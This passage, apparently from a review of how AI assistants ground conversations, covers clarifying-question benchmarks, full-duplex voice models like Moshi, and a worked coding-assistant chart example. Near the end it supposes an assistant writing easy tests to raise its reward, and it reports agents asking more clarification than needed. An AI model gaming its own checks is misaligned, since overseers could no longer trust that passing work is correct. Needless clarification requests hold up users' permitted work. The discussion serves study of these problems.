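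The same researchers built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests. A model passes if it asks a question when users would probably have to follow up on a direct answer, and answers directly when they wouldn't. The models they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered directly in 96% of the cases that needed no question, but asked a question in only 2% of the cases that needed one. The 2% figure may overstate the problem, because a small model chose the requests, and it predicted users' next moves only modestly better than chance. One request classed as needing a question is "What causes tailbone pain?", though a list of common causes would satisfy many people who ask that.

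*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten later models and found that they also tended to answer too early, and did worse as conversations grew longer or when the simulated user contradicted themselves.

Asking users more questions would also change the feedback they give afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, the experiment with planted errors, half of the 180 participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They felt better understood than the other half, but they spent less time reading each answer (55 seconds instead of 81) and wrote follow-up requests less often (40% of the time instead of 54%). Some of the drop in requests is good, because they had fewer personal preferences left to correct. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other half. They were most likely to miss errors on topics the assistant had asked about. If corrections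 fall after a developer adds such questions, the answers may not have improved by as much.

### Models that listen while they speak

Ordinary voice assistants are *half-duplex*: they wait for the user to finish before they respond. *Full-duplex* models let both sides talk at once, which allows interruptions and backchannels (*Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System*, 2025). The best-known design is Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai published in 2024. Several newer systems build on it.

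Moshi divides time into steps of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 per second. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes what happens at each step:

1. A codec, a program that converts sound into tokens and back, turns the latest 80 milliseconds of the user's audio into eight tokens.
2. The main network takes in three streams: the user's audio, the model's own audio, and a running transcript of the model's speech.
3. It predicts the next token of the transcript.
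4. A smaller network predicts eight audio tokens, which become the next 80 milliseconds of the model's voice.

With $u$ for the user's audio, $w$ for the model's words and $a$ for its audio, the policy at step $t$ is

$$\pi(w_t, a_t \mid u_{<t}, w_{<t}, a_{<t}).$$

With Moshi, $u$ grows at every step, whereas in a typed chat it stays fixed while the model writes its answer. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) points out that most transcript tokens are padding, because people say far fewer than 12.5 words or word pieces per second. An "mm-hm" that lasts 0.4 seconds covers five steps, so the model can react before the user has finished saying it. Moshi can't detect a nod, because it takes in only sound.

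Interruptions make grounding harder because a model can generate words before the user hears them. Suppose the assistant is reading out monthly sales and the user says, "Stop, why is that one so high?" The model may already have generated the words for May while the loudspeaker was still playing March, and would then explain the wrong month. *What Did I Just Say?* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by feeding the speech that the user has heard back into the model. In the paper's tests, models with this extra stream were better at responding to the last item spoken before an interruption.

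#### What the tests measure

The standard test, Full-Duplex-Bench, plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and checks when the model talks. The first version has 727 clips. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains that the test mainly measures how often the model takes the turn. The model should do this rarely when the user only pauses, and often when the user has finished or interrupts. The scores need to be read together, because a model that never spoke would get a perfect score for pauses.

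BayLing-Duplex, one of the systems compared in *D2* (2026), gave way every time it was interrupted, but its average delay was 5.2 seconds, and it wrongly started talking in more than a quarter of the pauses. *Context Spanning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model that gave more backchannels but also took the turn more often when it should have kept listening.

Version 1.5 tests what happens when someone speaks over the model. According to *DiffuPlex* (2026), it has 200 interruptions, 98 user backchannels, 100 cases in which someone talks to another person, and 100 with background speech. The test records whether the model responds to the overlapping speech or resumes what it was saying, and how quickly. Since the model should presumably resume after an ordinary "mm-hm", it could do well on backchannels by treating them as noise. But listeners' reactions helped Bavelas and colleagues'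 narrators tell the story better. A doubtful "hm?" should likewise make an assistant explain the chart differently, which is harder to score than whether it kept talking.

Newer tests measure more than timing. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) uses longer, multi-turn conversations. *InteractionBench* (2026) includes ten everyday conversations, such as planning a road trip, with 52 questions whose correct reply depends on what the user has said so far. For example, if the user asks which shop to go to but has never mentioned one, the model should say that they haven't mentioned one, rather than name a shop and assume common ground that doesn't exist.

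#### Use now and use in training

An interruption, like a typed correction, affects the current conversation but doesn't change the model's weights. Developers train models on collections of recorded conversations, often with each speaker on a separate channel.

These collections let a model learn from listeners' signals without anyone labelling them. *MultiTalk* (2026) continued Moshi's training on 54,400 hours of English and Chinese dialogue, and had it predict the user's audio as well as its own. At 12.5 steps per second, that is about 2.4 billion steps, each with a target from the user's side. This is close to how a robot learns by predicting its sensor readings. Many of the targets must be silence or the middle of a word, though, and a model can learn to predict a sigh without learning whether its explanation was good.

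Developers have also used reinforcement learning to improve several aspects of conversation in full-duplex models. *M3-DuplexBench* lists versions of Moshi and a related model, PersonaPlex, that were trained this way. It is unclear whether any company trains on the interruptions and sighs of its live users. Interruptions would be as hard to interpret as typed replies, since a user who has heard enough may cut off a good answer.

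### Error messages, tests and what the user wanted

A coding assistant gets frequent feedback without a listener. Each time it runs a program, the computer returns a result, often within a second. Suppose the sales table has five rows, in thousands of euros: January 120, February 135, March 150, March 150 and April 160. The user asks for a chart of monthly sales, and the assistant writes two lines of Python:

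```
monthly = table.groupby("month")["Sales"].sum()
monthly.plot(kind="bar")
```

| Run | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error: there is no column called "Sales" | Use the table's own spelling, "sales" |
| 2 | A chart appears, but a test for calendar order fails because April comes first | Keep the months in the order of the table |
| 3 | The order is right, and the bars add up to the table's total of 715 | None, since every test passes |

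The first result almost completely solves credit assignment, because it identifies the faulty name. The second depends on somebody having thought of the test, because the program had run without an error and this command normally sorts months alphabetically.

After the third run, the chart shows 300 for March, twice as much as any month except April. That is correct if the company made two sales of 150, and wrong if somebody entered the same sale twice. Checking the total can't distinguish these cases, because the table and the chart both include both rows. Another check could find the two identical rows, but rerunning it wouldn't show whether they record two sales or one.

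If a developer used these tests as the reward in training, the chart would get full marks either way. The model would learn to spell column names correctly and put months in order, but not when to question a repeated row. The result could be worse if the assistant wrote its own tests, because an easy test raises the reward as much as good code does. Evidence from the user, such as whether they keep the code, might arrive only after others have seen the chart.

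The assistant can ask, "March appears twice with the same amount. Is that one sale or two?" If the user replies "one", the March bar drops to 150. This is another case of grounding, and it works because the tools have already narrowed the uncertainty to something only the user knows.

Agents don't always ask so precisely. *LHAW* (2026) gave them long tasks with missing information and a simulated user to consult. A language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than necessary in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all the models, agents asked for too little in 26% of trials, and in 48% of the trials in which they failed the task. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, but difficult tasks could also make both poor questions and failures more likely.
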